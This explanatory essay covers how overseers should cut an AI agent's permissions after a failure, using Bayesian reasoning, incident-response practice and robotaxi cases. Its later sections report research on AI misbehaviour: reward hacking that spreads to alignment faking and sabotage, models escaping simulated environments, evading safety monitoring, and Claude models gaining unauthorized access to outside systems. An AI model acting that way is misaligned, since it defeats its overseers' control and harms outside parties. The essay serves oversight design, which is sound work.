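# After an agent fails: full permission reset, stepwise demotion or Bayesian updating

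## The decision that follows a failure

An AI agent is a program built around one or more AI models. It carries out tasks by acting on other software, for example by reading files, running commands or changing records. Its operators give it permissions that determine what it may access or change. When an agent damages something, the people who oversee it have to decide which permissions to take back, usually before anyone knows the cause. The fault may be limited to the kind of action that went wrong, or it may also affect everything else the agent does.

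Overseers have three main ways to respond to a failure. A full reset withdraws every permission and makes the agent earn each one again. Stepwise demotion moves the agent down one level. Bayesian updating revises the estimated probability of further harm and sets each permission accordingly. Factory inspectors who find one bad part in a batch face much the same choice, as do software teams whose new release breaks for one customer. Both trades have worked on the problem for far longer than AI agents have existed.

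### Agents, permissions and causes

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask its user before every step. Demotion relies on that separation because the overseer restricts what the agent may do without changing the model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define the holder of the permissions as the model together with the software around it (its instructions, memory, tools and planning loop). A fault can occur in any of these parts, so "the agent" has to mean all of them together.

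A permission is standing approval for an agent to take one kind of action on one kind of system. Permission levels rank how much the agent may do without asking, starting at level 0, which allows nothing. Real permissions cannot always be ranked this way. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a change can narrow an agent's authority in some respects while broadening it in others, so neither state ranks above the other. Ranked levels are still the usual simplification and are adequate for an example.

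Suppose a company has an agent that looks after its ordering system. The levels are:

- Level 0: nothing.
- Level 1: read logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity.
- Level 2: also write to test systems, copies on which no customer depends.
- Level 3: also submit changes to production, the live system, where a person reviews each change before it takes effect.
- Level 4: also write to production without review.

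*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do and why, has a ladder much like this one, from agents that may only propose code to agents that merge and deploy it unattended. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, identifies the main damage at low rungs as wasted time and misleading advice, and at high rungs as unsafe changes and slow recovery from them. This is a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

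The company's agent has worked at level 4 for several months. This morning it wrote one customer's credit balance into another customer's record. This was a failure, meaning a harmful action that the agent took under a permission it held.

The scope of the cause is the set of permissions, tasks or copies of the agent that the cause also affects. It is narrow if the cause is confined to the permission that failed. For example, the tool for unreviewed writes may skip a check that the customer's name and number match, while the reviewed route includes it. The scope is broad if, say, last week's model update left the agent worse at telling similar numbers apart. The agent will then also misread logs, spoil tests and submit wrong changes for review, some of which a tired reviewer will pass, and every other copy running the same model will have the same weakness. On the morning of the failure,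 the two cases look identical because each has produced one wrong balance in one record.

### The three policies as rules

Under a full reset, any failure sends the agent to level 0. To move up one level, the agent must then complete a set number of checked actions in a row without an error, called the clearance number. An error sets the count back to zero, and the count also restarts at each new level. Since level 0 allows nothing, the agent has to earn its first promotion through exercises, such as repeating old tasks on a copy of the system. With a clearance number of 50, the company's agent needs 200 error-free checked actions to return to level 4.

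Stepwise demotion uses the same counter and differs only in how far the agent drops. A failure moves the agent down one level, or some other small number fixed in advance, and never below 0. The company's agent goes from level 4 to level 3 and can return to level 4 after 50 clean checked actions. If the failure has a broad cause, though, the agent keeps three faulty permissions in the meantime. It would take three more failures to bring it down to level 0, where a full reset would put it immediately.

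Under Bayesian updating, the overseer keeps three figures for each permission: the probability *p* that the next action under it does harm, the loss *H* if it does, and the value *V* of letting the agent take that action without approval. The permission stands as long as *p* × *H* is no greater than *V*. A failure raises *p* for the permission the agent was using, and for others to the extent that they may share the cause. Each action that passes a check lowers *p* again, and a withdrawn permission returns once *p* × *H* falls back to *V* or below. The result may match a full reset or a single step down, or it may be a combination that isn't on the demotion ladder, such as test writes still allowed but log reading stopped.

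Bayesian updating is more flexible than a full reset or stepwise demotion, but it requires three estimates for each permission, and it sets permissions badly when those estimates are bad. An overseer can write either of the fixed rules in one line of configuration and quickly check whether the system followed it.

### Probability and expected loss

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five past failures of this kind had a broad cause. The prior, which is the probability of a broad cause before looking at new evidence, is then 0.2. The overseer checks the agent's recent writes to test systems and finds another pair of swapped customer numbers.

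How much that finding should count depends on its likelihood, the probability of such a finding under each kind of cause. Say it is 0.6 if the cause is broad and 0.1 if the cause is narrow, because the agent makes the odd slip anyway. Out of 100 such failures, 20 would have a broad cause and 12 of those would show a swap in the test systems; 80 would have a narrow cause and 8 of those would show one. So among the 20 failures that show a swap, 12 have a broad cause. The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is 12/20, or 0.6. Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum:

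posterior = (prior × likelihood if broad) ÷ (prior × likelihood if broad + (1 − prior) × likelihood if narrow)

Had the search turned up nothing, the same rule would give 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72), which is 0.1.

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a full reset costs $10,000 in staff time, whatever the cause, while stepwise demotion costs $2,000 in staff time and, if the cause is broad, another $30,000 in damage before somebody notices. If the posterior probability of a broad cause is 0.6, the expected loss from stepwise demotion is $2,000 + 0.6 × $30,000, or $20,000, so the full reset is cheaper. At 0.1 it is $5,000, so stepwise demotion is cheaper. The break-even probability, at which the two cost the same, is about 0.27. An overseer who never looked at the test systems would stay at the prior of 0.2, expect to lose $8,000 from stepwise demotion,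 and choose it, even when a search would have raised the probability above the break-even point.

### How permission schemes of 2026 treat failure

Designers of permission schemes for agents mostly agree that authority should rise slowly and fall fast. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design pattern that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, proposes to its customers, says to "Promote slowly, demote immediately". It has four tiers, from read-only access to full access with an audit afterwards. The agent is scored from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, and it rises only if the score stays above the promotion threshold for that whole window. When its safety score drops below a floor, or the system detects an injection (planted text meant to hijack the agent), the agent "moves down". AWS does not say how many tiers the agent drops or give a reason for dropping any particular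 number. The pattern also has an emergency stop that denies every tool call, but it gives no rule for choosing between that and a demotion.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) describes policies of this kind as "rarely specified or measured" and sets out its own in full. The agent has a readiness score, which combines trust, stability and risk, and six levels that correspond to bands of that score. It rises one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the top of its current band. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent drops immediately to the level that matches its new score. The size of the demotion therefore depends on the size of the fall, which is not true of most schemes. But the thresholds are design values that nobody has calibrated, and a decline in steps of 0.10 or less never lowers the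 level, as the rule implies and a simulation confirms.

Other schemes count incidents. In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30 percent of its current score at each anomaly, which takes it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. It loses write permission after the second anomaly and all permissions after the third. Each normal outcome closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8 after its first anomaly. The timing of the total cut-off depends heavily on these constants, ranging from 1 to 10 anomalies across the 23 settings that Suresh and Gao tried. Requests that the system refused also count as anomalies, so an agent can lose trust without a failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a similar trigger in the company's coding agent, which falls back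 to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

A few sources specify how far to cut an agent's permissions after a failure. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), an individual's unfinished draft for the internet standards process, prescribes an immediate one-level increase in the assurance required for the affected class of action after a failed check. The stated reason is that a missed safety event is usually far worse than a period of extra checking. That is a good argument for acting immediately, but it does not show that one level is enough. If missed events are so much worse, the same argument could support removing all permissions.

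Some designs let a single critical failure remove an agent's authority to act on its own. In *GATE-DT* (2026), an architecture for retail systems, a critical security violation can drop an agent straight to a level at which all autonomous action stops. The system then restores autonomy one level at a time. The unsigned website Agentic Trust describes a ladder of four ranks, from Intern to Principal. A critical incident at any rank returns the agent to Intern, where it can read but not act. Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses the same four ranks.

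Few schemes match the cut in an agent's permissions to the scope of whatever caused the failure. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes one that comes close, which Microsoft uses in production for agents that repair its cloud network. Too many failures in one category of incident move an agent to a lower trust level for that category alone. A spike across all categories can put the whole system into advisory mode, where people carry out every action. This separates narrow causes from broad ones by where the failures occur, so it needs several failures to work, and the company with the wrong balance has only one.

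Schemes that assign trust separately to each skill assume that a failure in one skill does not justify demoting the others. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent can qualify leads with full autonomy but only draft contract negotiations, and an automatic controller can downgrade a skill after a severe regression. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also demotes agents automatically, skill by skill, but requires a person to authorize every promotion. If the fault lies in the model that all the skills share, demoting one skill leaves the others exposed to the same fault.

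Shajari gives the most general treatment. In this account, an agent's authority rests on evidence, such as test results, and each piece of evidence applies only under certain conditions. A graph records which permissions depend on which evidence. If the company replaces the model, tests of the old model remain genuine but may no longer apply, and the graph identifies the permissions that rested on them. For an agent that has changed through learning, Shajari lists three possible responses: reduce selected authority to a sandbox, to recommendations or to approval-only work until new evidence arrives; keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies; or keep prior authority where existing evidence already covers the change. Each deployment's policy determines which response to use. Shajari also warns that a single anomaly does not prove a behavioural fault. This approach resembles Bayesian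 updating, but it uses grades such as "supported" and "degraded" instead of probabilities.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes automatic circuit breakers. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or a detector flags suspicious behaviour, the system should immediately invalidate the agent's active access tokens and those of agents further down the delegation chain. Elsewhere in the paper, the response depends on whether the failure is reversible. A reversible failure may lead only to an automatic handover of the task, while an irreversible one in critical work calls for termination or a human decision. Reversibility is a sensible guide to how much damage the next failure could do, but a poor guide to how much of the agent's work is affected. The company can correct a wrong balance in a minute, but whatever caused the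 error may still affect everything the agent does.

Tomašev and colleagues also make the response depend on urgency. If there is time, the delegator can diagnose the cause and weigh the options; otherwise, it needs a response prepared in advance. An agent with unreviewed write access to live customer records is an urgent case, because it can damage another record while someone is still reading the log of the first failure.

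## Stopping the harm before the cause is known

Software operators face the same urgency when a new release breaks a live service. They often do a rollback, replacing the release with an earlier version that worked, before anyone has found the fault. To do this, they need to know roughly when the trouble began and which version was running before that, but not what is wrong with the new one.

On April 27, 2022, a configuration change at Google delayed Gmail deliveries worldwide. Engineers rolled the change back, and service returned to normal 65 minutes after the trouble began. Google also decided to release later changes in stages, so that a bad one would reach fewer people. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) includes this incident among 950 collected from the public reports of five cloud services.

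Rollback is useful because many failures follow a change. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to one of the company's books on running large services, covers thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37 percent of them and configuration changes another 31 percent, so operators had a recent change they could try undoing in about two-thirds of outages. The figures do not show how often they did so.

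Two studies of Microsoft come closer to that. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined severe incidents in a large cloud service. Slides of the same title by another engineer, Satarin (2023), give the study's figures for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) similarly examined incidents in the company's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024.

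| How the incident ended | Teams, % (Satarin) | AI services, % (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Infrastructure change | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| Configuration fix | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Ad hoc fix | 11.8 | 22.4 |
| Code fix | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9 | 19.7 |

Rollback was the most common remedy for Teams and the third most common outcome for the AI services, but it ended fewer than a quarter of the incidents in either group. Code fixes were rare, although code bugs caused 27.0 percent of the Teams incidents and 21.5 percent of the AI ones. Engineers mostly restored service without repairing the code. Even so, an engineer who replaces a worn-out processor or calls a supplier has usually worked out where the fault lies. Rollbacks and ad hoc fixes require the least diagnosis. Ad hoc fixes are improvised steps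 against the symptom, such as limiting how many requests one customer can send. Together, rollbacks and ad hoc fixes ended 34 percent of the Teams incidents and 38 percent of the AI ones.

Rollback was also significantly faster than correcting code or configuration by hand in the Teams incidents, according to Satarin. Diagnosis is especially slow for AI services because one symptom can have many causes. Unexpected model output, for example, can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse, according to Chen and colleagues. On average, the AI incidents took about 70 percent longer to bring under control than incidents in Microsoft's other services.

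### How withdrawing permissions differs from a rollback

A rollback is safe if operators have a known good state to return to, if they can undo the new version's changes to the data or the old version can work with the changed data, and if the downtime does no harm. An update that converts every customer record to a new format may fail the second condition, because the old version may be unable to read the records.

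Withdrawing all of an agent's permissions puts it in a known good state. At level 0 the agent cannot act, so it can do no further damage itself, whatever the cause, and nobody has to find a version that worked. Demotion to level 3 doesn't give the same assurance. The company's agent may have done well at that level some months ago, but if last week's update changed its model, the agent now running has no record there. Demotion restores only the old permissions. To restore the old agent, the company would have to bring back the earlier model, instructions, tools and memory together, since rolling back the model alone would leave any planted text in the agent's memory.

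Withdrawing the agent's permissions prevents further acts but doesn't reverse the changes it has already made to data. The wrong balance stays in the customer's record, and the customer can spend it. If the agent has sent emails or payments, the company may be unable to get them back.

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 had the same limit. The update made the model in ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which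 took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

On May 2 OpenAI still had only an early assessment of the cause. It suspected that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, had together weakened a training signal that limited sycophancy. Pre-release tests had generally looked good, so they helped little in finding the fault. Waiting for a diagnosis would have left the update running for days longer in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used each week. The rollback also removed whatever was good in the update, including work on memory and fresher data, and it could not undo advice that users had already followed.

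### When stopping does harm

The third condition, a harmless stopped state, failed in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of the city and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests still arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in traffic waiting. The company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

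During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This is the number of stops, though some accounts treat it as the number of cars. Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet is about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

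*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so freeing one car could mean moving another first.

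Each stop was a precaution, and probably a reasonable one for a single car at a single junction. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, but this blackout triggered them across the city at once.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. A car halted in a junction has to drive a little further before it is safely parked. Engineers call a safe stopped state a minimal risk condition, and California's rules of April 2026 require manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach it. Waiting can make a stop worse. After fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

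The company's ordering agent also needs a safe way to stop. If it halts in the middle of an update, it may leave a record locked so that nobody else can change it, and orders will pile up until someone takes over the queue. Its designers can define a safe stopping point for each task, at which the record is complete and unlocked and a named person has the remaining work. But the agent would have to take a few more actions to reach that point, and the overseer has just lost confidence in it. It is safer to have an ordinary program release the locks and redirect the queue. If the company has no such program, the harm from an unsafe stop counts against withdrawing the agent.

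### Freeze, revoke, preserve, repair

After a failure, the overseer should freeze the agent's running tasks, revoke its credentials, preserve the logs and repair the damage, in that order.

Freezing comes first because revoking a key may not stop work already under way. A connection can stay open after the key that opened it has expired, and the agent may have started other agents with their own keys. But freezing can leave work half-finished. If the agent is moving a $500 credit between two accounts and freezes after subtracting it from the first, $500 goes missing from the books. Databases prevent this by grouping changes into transactions, so that either all the changes take effect or none do, but a transaction can't cover an email or a payment through another company's system. Someone therefore has to list the tasks in progress and finish or reverse each one. Suspending the agent's program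 is also better than shutting it down, which would erase its working memory.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. Revoking them fails if the overseer overlooks one, and it can break other software that shares a key with the agent. An intrusion is the hardest case, because someone who planted instructions in a file the agent read, or who stole its keys, may have other ways in.

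*Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, joint guidance from the cybersecurity authorities of five countries, includes "preemptive credential resets" among common mistakes (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2020; listed by CISA, 2020, as AA20-245A). An intruder probably holds several credentials and will respond to the loss of one by using another, creating new ones or forging them. The reset also reveals that the defenders know about the intrusion, and the intruder may then hide their tracks or do more damage. The authorities recommend resetting credentials in a planned operation that includes every compromised account. Defenders who would rather not alert the intruder can contain the affected accounts by reducing their privileges.

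The guidance concerns human intruders in a network, and watching one for a while may do little harm. But an agent that is writing wrong balances does damage for as long as it runs. A reasonable compromise is for the company to revoke the agent's own credentials immediately, accepting that an intruder might notice, and leave all other resets until someone has traced which accounts the agent's keys gave it access to.

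The authorities also put evidence earlier than the order given here. They tell responders to collect logs and other traces before mitigating, because early mitigation can destroy the contents of a computer's memory. Suspending the agent avoids much of this problem, since its memory survives while someone copies it. The copy should include the model version, the instructions, whatever the agent read before the failure, and every tool call with its result, and it should be stored somewhere the agent cannot write. Many systems delete their logs automatically after a few weeks, but the authorities recommend keeping them for at least a year. They also warn against discussing the response over the affected network, which for an agent would include any chat channel it can read.

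Losing this evidence makes the next decision worse. The second pair of swapped customer numbers pointed to a broad cause, and the overseer could find it only because a record of the agent's test writes had survived.

Repair comes last because it overwrites evidence. Restoring last night's backup would erase every correct order since then along with the errors. Adding a dated correction to each wrong record takes longer but keeps the good work and the history of the error. Someone also has to check where the wrong figure went, because correcting the database does not correct an invoice that has already gone out. The agent should not do the repairs itself while its fault is unknown. If the company fixes one balance and then gives the agent its permission back, it makes another mistake on the authorities' list, which is to fix the symptoms but not the root cause.

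These steps need preparation. Satarin notes that in 30 percent of the Teams incidents, mitigation was delayed even after engineers had identified the cause, because of poor documentation, poor procedures or manual deployment steps. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends writing down a few standard responses in advance and using them regularly, since unfamiliar tools are dangerous in an emergency. A good standard response can also contain the problem until morning, so nobody has to wake an expert at 2 a.m.

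### The temporary hold

The overseer can first suspend permissions for a few hours while someone investigates, and decide afterwards which ones the agent should have. This hold implies no judgment about the agent. If the cause turns out to be narrow, the agent gets its unaffected permissions back, whereas after a full reset it would have to earn them again level by level.

Software developers are often advised to contain an incident with the smallest action they can easily undo. *Mitigate and roll back safely*, a lesson from an online course, recommends switching off one feature rather than rolling back a release that carried ten unrelated changes. For the company's agent, that would mean switching off only the tool for unreviewed writes. But this contains the harm only if the cause is narrow, and nobody yet knows whether it is. Suspending everything for an afternoon also covers a broad cause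 and is just as easy to undo. The case for a small first action is much stronger when the agent has no safe way to stop.

Waymo experienced both kinds of withdrawal in November 2026. On November 18 it paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A week earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems and submits data on how it has done so (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all five areas where they had used them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses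 all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Until April 2026, the department could formally penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it seldom did either. According to the California State Assembly paper, in August 2023 the department responded to a series of disruptive incidents by negotiating a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet of Cruise, another robotaxi company. The department can now order such a cut, or restrict the places, road types, weather or hours in which a company's cars may drive. An overseer who can only reset all of an agent's permissions may also be slow to do so.

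A hold needs an end time and a rule for what happens then. If permissions return automatically, a faulty agent may resume work before a busy team has examined it. If they stay suspended until somebody acts, the hold can become a full reset that nobody chose. The company could set a four-hour limit, name the person who must decide, and extend the hold only if that person gives a reason.

We can use the costs in the earlier example to work out how long a hold is worth keeping. An overseer who decides immediately will choose stepwise demotion and expect to lose $8,000. Suppose a hold gives the overseer time to search the test systems first. In 20 of 100 such failures, the search finds a second swap and the overseer chooses a full reset, which costs $10,000. In the other 80, it finds nothing and stepwise demotion has an expected cost of $5,000. The average cost is 0.2 × $10,000 + 0.8 × $5,000,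 or $6,000, so the search saves $2,000. If it costs $250 an hour for people to do the agent's work during the hold, the hold is worthwhile as long as the search takes less than eight hours.

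## Estimating how far the cause reaches

During the hold, the overseer has to find out what else the cause of the wrong balance affects. That cause could lie in at least five places.

| Where the fault lies | What else it affects | A finding that would point there |
|---|---|---|
| One permission | Nothing else | The tool for unreviewed writes skips the name check, and the reviewed route includes it |
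| A class of similar actions | Every task that involves matching customer numbers | Test writes contain swapped numbers, while other kinds of work are clean |
| The surrounding software | Every agent that uses the same instructions, memory or tools | A different model makes the same error in the same software |
| The model | Every copy of it, in any software | Another department's agent has the same model but other tools, and makes the same error |
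| An outside attacker | Whatever the attacker can reach, including systems the agent never used | The agent had read planted text, and makes no error without it |

These causes can overlap. Planted text does harm only if the model follows it, so a successful attack also exposes a weakness in every copy of the model. In the calculations below, a cause counts as broad if it can spoil work done under more than one permission.

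### Four ways to narrow it down

The overseer can start by trying to reproduce the failure, rerunning the agent on a copy of the system with the same inputs. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the error may appear in one run and not in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, three reruns would all miss the error about half the time.

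If the error recurs, the overseer can change one factor at a time. The company might restore last month's model and leave the instructions, memory and tools as they are. If the error then disappears, the model update probably contributed to it. But a few clean reruns aren't enough evidence. If 9 runs in 43 fail, it takes 13 clean runs in a row before the chance of getting them by luck, with the failure rate unchanged, falls below 5 percent. If one run in 1,000 fails, it takes about 3,000. Investigators of rare failures can save time by restarting the agent from a saved point just before the mistake.

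A change that stops the error may leave part of the cause in place. Suppose the update made the agent worse at telling similar numbers apart, and the tool for unreviewed writes lacked a name check. The wrong balance occurred only because both faults were present, so adding the check would prevent another. The agent would still misread logs, but the overseer might conclude that the cause was narrow. After any successful fix, somebody should test the agent on work that the fix does not affect.

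Past logs can show errors that nobody noticed under other permissions, and when those errors began. If the swapped numbers in the test systems start on the day of the model update, the update is the most likely cause. If they go back a year, the cause is something older.

The overseer can also test the failed agent's model in different software, and a different model in the failed agent's software. If only the first test reproduces the error, the fault is probably in the model. If only the second does, it is probably in the software. If both do, the data may be wrong, for example because two customers really have the same number. If neither does, the error may occur only when this model runs in this software.

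### Updating the probability of a broad cause

The earlier example started from a prior of 20 percent. Suppose instead that the company counts its past failures and finds a broad cause in 4 out of 40. It then starts from 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. With odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood if broad ÷ likelihood if narrow)

The failure itself is evidence of how far the cause reaches. Swapping two similar customer numbers might be five times as likely under a broad cause, such as a model that has become worse at reading numbers, as under a narrow one. Prior odds of 1 to 9 for a broad cause would then become 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent. If the agent had instead failed an hour after an engineer edited only the tool for unreviewed writes, the failure might be only half as likely under a broad cause. The odds would then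 become 0.5 to 9, or about 5 percent.

With the losses assumed earlier, a full reset has the lower expected loss when the probability of a broad cause is above about 27 percent. To raise that probability from 10 percent to 27 percent, the evidence must be about 3.3 times as likely under a broad cause as under a narrow one. Few overseers could estimate this ratio so precisely. An overseer who can say only that it lies between 2 and 10 gets a probability between 18 and 53 percent. That range includes 27 percent, so the overseer needs more evidence before choosing.

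A second finding multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. Another five-to-one finding would raise the odds from 5:9 to 25:9, a probability of 74 percent. But if two swapped numbers come from the same mislabelled file, they count as one finding.

Finding no errors is also evidence, and its strength depends on how many actions were checked. Suppose a broad cause would produce an error in one of every 500 actions under the other permissions, and a narrow cause would produce none. From the 10 percent prior, 100 clean actions reduce the probability of a broad cause only to 8 percent, 500 reduce it to 4 percent, and 1,500 reduce it to half a percent. Even these reductions assume that the checker catches every error and that the checked actions resemble the ones at risk.

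### Priors from common-cause failures

Reliability engineers ran into this problem with equipment that has a spare. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in 10,000. But a flood or the wrong lubricant can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share of each unit's failures, called beta (β), comes from causes that disable every unit at once. If *p* is the probability that one pump fails, then:

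probability that both fail ≈ β × *p* + ((1 − β) × *p*)²

With *p* at 0.01 and beta at 0.1, this is about 0.00108, or roughly eleven times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes.

Beta is also the probability that a unit's failure has a shared cause. If each permission counts as a unit, beta is the prior probability of a broad cause. The company's 4 failures out of 40 give a beta of 0.1.

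A company with a shorter record might find that none of its 12 past failures had a broad cause. Setting the prior to zero would be a mistake, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A common remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one to the count of broad causes and two to the count of failures, which gives 1/14, or about 7 percent.

For hardware, engineers commonly use a beta between about 1 and 10 percent. Those values are probably too low for an agent's permissions, since the same AI model does the work under all of them, whereas two pumps have separate motors. The beta-factor model is also crude, because it assumes a shared cause disables everything. A fault in reading customer numbers would spoil only some of the agent's work. More elaborate versions add a separate probability for each further unit that fails.

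Beta also depends on whether the units are permissions or copies. Identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so beta across copies is close to 1 for a defect in the program itself. In October 2021, a test vehicle from the robotaxi company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles quickly withdrew the company's permit, according to the California State Assembly paper. Federal investigators later traced the crash to a diagnostic function that could flag a trivial rounding difference as an error in the car's location, which would cause the driving system to shut down. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds of the shutdown.

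The fault was tiny, and the recall covered only three vehicles. Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately after the crash, and the federal regulator decided that the vehicles did not need to leave the road permanently. By late 2022 the company had a permit again, though only with a safety driver on board. Stopping every car was still sensible on the day of the crash, because nobody yet knew the cause and any fault in the shared software would be in all of them. Once investigators had found the error, the case for a broad restriction was much weaker.

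### How misbehaviour spreads within a model

A fault in an AI model can also spread from one kind of behaviour to another. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and a grader scores the results. Some environments have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking, as when a coding model alters the tests instead of repairing the program.

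In 2025 Anthropic studied whether a model that learns this habit also picks up others. Researchers took a pretrained model, gave it hints about how to hack, and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack, as expected. At exactly the same point in training, it began considering malicious goals, cooperating with bad actors, pretending to be aligned and sabotaging research, according to the company's summary, which thezvi quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. "Emergent misalignment" means this kind of spread from one narrow habit to much wider misbehaviour.

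Learning to hack does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. When the researchers presented hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but did not misbehave more widely. So two models can cheat in the same way, one from a narrow cause and the other from a broad one, and the overseer has to test them on unrelated tasks to tell which is which. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, reports some of the same spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour without using a company's production training environments.

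Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger test. The company trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. It then placed the model in simulated situations, where another AI model supplied the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The model from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

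Anthropic later reported that, in a simplified simulation of one attack, the model trained to exploit flaws carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52 percent), while eight production models never did. Those eight had encountered some flawed environments too, since a review in spring 2026 flagged more than 10 percent of the company's production environments for various problems. The amount of training in flawed environments therefore seems to matter, although a simulation with deliberately easy exploits can't show how much is too much.

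One explanation is that a model learns to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers wanted. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking, and compares it to a medical program that learns to recognize which hospital took an X-ray rather than the signs of disease. The program gets the right answers as long as the sick patients mostly come from one hospital. An agent with this fault can likewise have a long clean record under the usual checks. More clean results from those checks would be about equally likely with or without the fault, so they would barely change the odds that the agent has it.

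These experiments can help an overseer judge what a particular failure implies, but they don't supply a prior for agents in ordinary use, because the researchers created the fault on purpose. If the company's agent had met a locked record and found a way around the lock, the overseer would have reason to suspect its conduct in all its work. A swapped number looks more like a slip. Even if the model is at fault, the fault may affect only its work with numbers, and not whether it respects its limits.

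### Anthropic's changing explanation

During the summer of 2026, Anthropic revised its view of how far one set of failures extended. The company measures its models' hacking ability by asking them to break into simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the real internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

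The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it to them. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, so on this account the fault lay mainly there. If that is right, any model would have been safe in a properly sealed environment.

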